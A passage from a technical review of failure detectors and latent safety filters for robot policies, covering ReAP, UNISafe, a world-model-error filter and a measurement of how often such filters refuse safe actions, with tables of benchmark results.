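| logpZO | 0.475 | 0.714 | 0.645 | 0.545 |
| SAFE, two-layer network | 0.622 | 0.758 | 0.589 | 0.551 |
| ReAP, current risk only | 0.671 | 0.750 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| ReAP, forecast risk only | 0.683 | 0.755 | 0.695 | 0.640 |
| ReAP, both | 0.701 | 0.780 | 0.701 | 0.651 |

The forecast depends on the actions, since its score with OpenVLA fell from 0.683 to 0.618 when Liu and colleagues swapped in actions from another run of the same task. But forecasting risk scored only 0.005 to 0.014 higher than estimating current risk, so most of ReAP's lead over the other detectors seems to come from its image features. On a real robot, ReAP did best on two of three tasks and slightly worse than SAFE on the third, folding cloth.

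The forecast adds about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that π₀.₅ needs to plan a chunk, so a system could use it to hold back a dangerous chunk. Liu and colleagues only recorded the alarms and let the robot continue, so their experiments don't show how many failures ReAP would have prevented.

### Safety filters in a world model

A safety filter replaces actions that it rates as too risky. It can rate them with a world model, a network that compresses observations into a latent state *z* and predicts the next state *z*′ after an action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces a filter of this kind called UNISafe.

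A classifier gives each latent state a safety margin ℓ(*z*), which is negative if the state is a failure. The filter also needs to look ahead, because a state can be safe now but leave no way to avoid a failure later. It therefore learns a value *V*, the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Leaving out a discount factor that training uses,

*V*(*z*) = min(ℓ(*z*), max over actions of *V*(*z*′))

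Suppose a robot is pulling a block out of a stack, and its current margin is 0.8. Pulling slowly leads to a state with a value of 0.3, and pulling fast leads to one with a value of −0.2. The current value is then 0.3. If the policy proposes pulling fast, the filter rejects the action because the next state's value is below a small threshold, such as 0.1. It substitutes the action its own safety policy recommends, which is to pull slowly.

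This works only if the world model's predictions are right. In one example, the training data never showed a car entering a dangerous zone, and the world model predicted that a car driving into the zone would jump to a safe place. The predicted state resembled the training data, so a novelty detector that read only that state would miss the problem, much as it does with feature collapse.

UNISafe measures how novel the combination of state and action is. Several networks predict the next state, and their disagreement *u* serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The filter calculates *u* using a definition of entropy that is easier to compute than the usual one. Conformal calibration on whole runs sets a limit ε, and the safety margin becomes the smaller of ℓ(*z*) and κ(ε − *u*), where κ is a positive constant. With κ = 1, a limit of 1 and a disagreement of 1.5, the margin is at most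 −0.5, however safe the predicted state looks. The filter avoids actions that lead to a negative margin, just as it avoids known failures.

Seo and colleagues tested filters on a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without the top one falling off:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
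| Novelty only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe, which uses both known failures and novelty, prevented more failures than filters that used only one of them. A filter based on total uncertainty, which includes aleatoric uncertainty (randomness in the outcomes themselves), often stopped the robot from finishing its task. UNISafe still intervened about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the filter that used only known failures. On a real robot playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sets of actions that had brought the tower down, and UNISafe reduced the number of collapses. Its conformal guarantee limits only how often it mistakes familiar transitions for unfamiliar ones, not how often the robot fails.

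### World models that are confidently wrong

Several networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, which keeps their disagreement low. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement among UNISafe's networks stayed low and was still below the limit when the car hit an obstacle.

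Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the state the encoder computes from the next image. The size of recent errors sets a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest value *V* of any state within it. For example, the predicted state might have a value of 0.3. If recent errors are small, the lowest value within the radius might be 0.25, and the action goes ahead. If the car has been moving further than predicted, the radius grows and might include a state with a value of −0.1, in which case the filter steps in.

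They tested four filters in 480 runs on a real robot that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The runs replayed recorded actions, half of which had originally led to failure. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the new filter rescued at least twice as many failing runs as any other. It takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 for UNISafe, but this was fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second. Its main weakness is that it can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong, which may be too late if the first wrong prediction comes when the accident happens.

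In a separate simulation, the robot had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. UNISafe had the fewest failures when Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model, but it often treated the situation as unfamiliar and stalled. The new filter had more failures but finished the task more often.

### Excessive refusals

A filter can also refuse safe actions because its latent state lacks the information to distinguish them from dangerous ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this by grouping similar combinations of state and action into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one dangerous action.

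A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every cell containing a dangerous action if it is to refuse all the dangerous actions in the data. It would then also refuse at least 45% of the safe actions. A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap isn't a strict limit for it, but no classifier can separate two cases with identical latent states and actions.

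Mootz and colleagues tested three kinds of latent state in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. Only the camera images showed where the block was. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions:

| Latent state that the filter reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
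| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision, versus 7% with the separate encoder.

The world model's own latent state did not retain the block's position. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes in which the same action was safe or dangerous depending on where the block was, and the filter that used this latent state could not distinguish the two scenes in any pair. It met its overall limit of about 2% but accepted 15% of the dangerous actions that involved the block, compared with 3% for the filter that used the separate encoder. But the separate encoder learned from labelled collisions in a single maze, so it might discard information about a new kind of hazard, just as the world model discarded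 the block's position.
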